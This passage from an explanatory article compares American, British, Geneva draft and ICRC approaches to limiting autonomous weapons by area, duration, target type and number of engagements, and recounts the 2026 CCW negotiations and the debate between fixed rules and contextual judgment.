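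The American duty on area and time is based on the commander's intent, whereas the British limit depends on what the tests support. Suppose a search munition has been tested only in clear weather and a commander wants to use it in smoke. Limiting it to 5 square kilometres and three minutes would satisfy the American duty on area and time, though the separate duty to test realistically might still stop the mission. Under the British approach, smoke is outside the approved domain however small the area, because the munition has not been tested in it.

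Engineers can use instruments to enforce a domain defined by altitude, wind speed or hours of daylight, but if the domain includes "few civilian vehicles", someone has to count the vehicles. JSP 936 does not set a single number for "acceptable" performance across all projects, so each project team has to justify its own.

### What the Geneva text would limit

International negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of experts from those states spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

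Much of the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), could be used directly in a mission order. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and ensure that it can be deactivated in time or can destroy or disable itself. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

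Limiting the number of engagements is especially easy, because software only has to count them. The limit matters more for a drone that can fire repeatedly than for a munition with one warhead. If the recognition software would wrongly identify ten vehicles as targets in a search area, a drone limited to two engagements can hit at most two of them, although the limit does not make any single attack more accurate.

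Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use. Engineers could enforce this with a sidecar that the learned software cannot write to. A drone could then learn a better search pattern but could not enlarge its permitted area or add buses to its target list.

The draft uses "should" for all these measures. Its wording on unpredictable effects is stronger: it prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A planner who launches a search munition can anticipate where it will search, when it will stop and how large its explosion will be, but not which vehicle it will hit. The prohibition could rule out every search munition if it covers that uncertainty, while almost any weapon with a test report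 might pass if a statistical estimate is enough. The phrase about circumstances at least gives a lawyer grounds to reject clear-weather test results for an attack in smoke.

The American directive and the Geneva text also define autonomous weapons differently. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one that the military intends to use only against targets an operator has selected. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said on 4 September 2026 that the Geneva definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. A drone with an unused mode for selecting its own targets might be semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the Geneva text. The two texts largely agree on target groups. The chair distinguished a particular formation identified by the people planning an attack from a class of targets within which the weapon chooses.

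### The Red Cross's proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that go beyond existing humanitarian law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the limits in a later draft, from July, and adds two restrictions on targets.

One proposed rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The weapon would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and recognise when a fighter is wounded or surrendering. The prohibition avoids this problem by keeping people off the target list. An inspector could check a written list fairly easily, but a learned recogniser might still mistake a person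 for something on it.

One proposed limit on targets would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. A weapon could identify that bus correctly and still attack it after it had stopped being a lawful target. With a tank, the weapon mostly has to identify the object rather than determine its current use.

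The restriction would not stop a recogniser from mistaking a tractor for a tank. It would also rule out some lawful targets, such as a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, though commanders could still attack the lorry with a weapon that a person aims. The radars that Harpy attacks would remain permissible targets, but the propane tanks that the Molniya software reportedly targeted generally would not.

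| | Directive 3000.09 | December 2025 draft | ICRC's additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and duration | Must match the commander's intentions | States should limit both | None |
| Targets | No class of target banned outright | Limited types, military objects only | No people; only objects military by nature |
| Number of engagements | No separate limit | States should limit it | None |
| Unpredictable effects | Tests must give sufficient confidence | Prohibited if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | None, but keep requirements for predictability and reliability |

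### What survived, and what states decided in November

The July draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted overnight on 4–5 September dropped all four requirements, as well as references to design, development and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening widely supported provisions. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply.

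Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that on 1 September the draft still listed restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements. It does not mention these among the later cuts, so some version of them may well have survived. Losing the references to design and development still matters, because a commander cannot impose a time limit on a weapon built without a way to stop.

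The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations at the General Assembly in October. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under the consensus rule, a single objection could have blocked the rules.

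### Fixed limits or judgment in context

Supporters of a treaty want to settle some questions before a commander faces them in battle. At a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued for a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It warned that without one, competing national interpretations could undermine the law. The proposed limits are mostly categories, and neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposals set a numerical maximum for area or duration.

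Russia told the same meeting that existing law is enough, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons can reduce harm under humanitarian law. Turkey accepted the September text on the understanding that human control does not mean constant direct control in every phase of use. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment and, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

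The case for flexibility is strong when the proposed limit is a single number. Suppose a recogniser wrongly declares 1 per cent of the non-target objects it sees to be targets. Searching one square kilometre of a city with 500 non-target vehicles would produce five false declarations on average, while searching 100 square kilometres of sea with two fishing boats would produce 0.02. A universal cap of 10 square kilometres would allow the city search and forbid the sea search. The argument is much weaker against the ICRC's categories. A ban on targeting people does not depend on the size of the area searched, so states that oppose the ban need a different reason.

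A sceptic can reply that a military could comply with either kind of rule without accepting much of a limit. An order could confine a drone to an area the size of a province for 12 hours, and a commander could certify that this was appropriate. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so a new order could change what they do without any change to the machine. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, quotes Belgium, which warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs and pleaded for a text with some effect in the real world.

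Requiring planners to record their reasons in figures before launch would make it harder to comply with a rule only on paper. For a search munition, the figures would include the size of the search area, the search time, the number of civilian vehicles expected there, and the recogniser's measured error rate in similar conditions. The rule could let the commander decide how much risk to accept. If planners had recorded an estimate of ten vehicles and the drone's video showed 200, investigators and later planners would know which assumption had failed.
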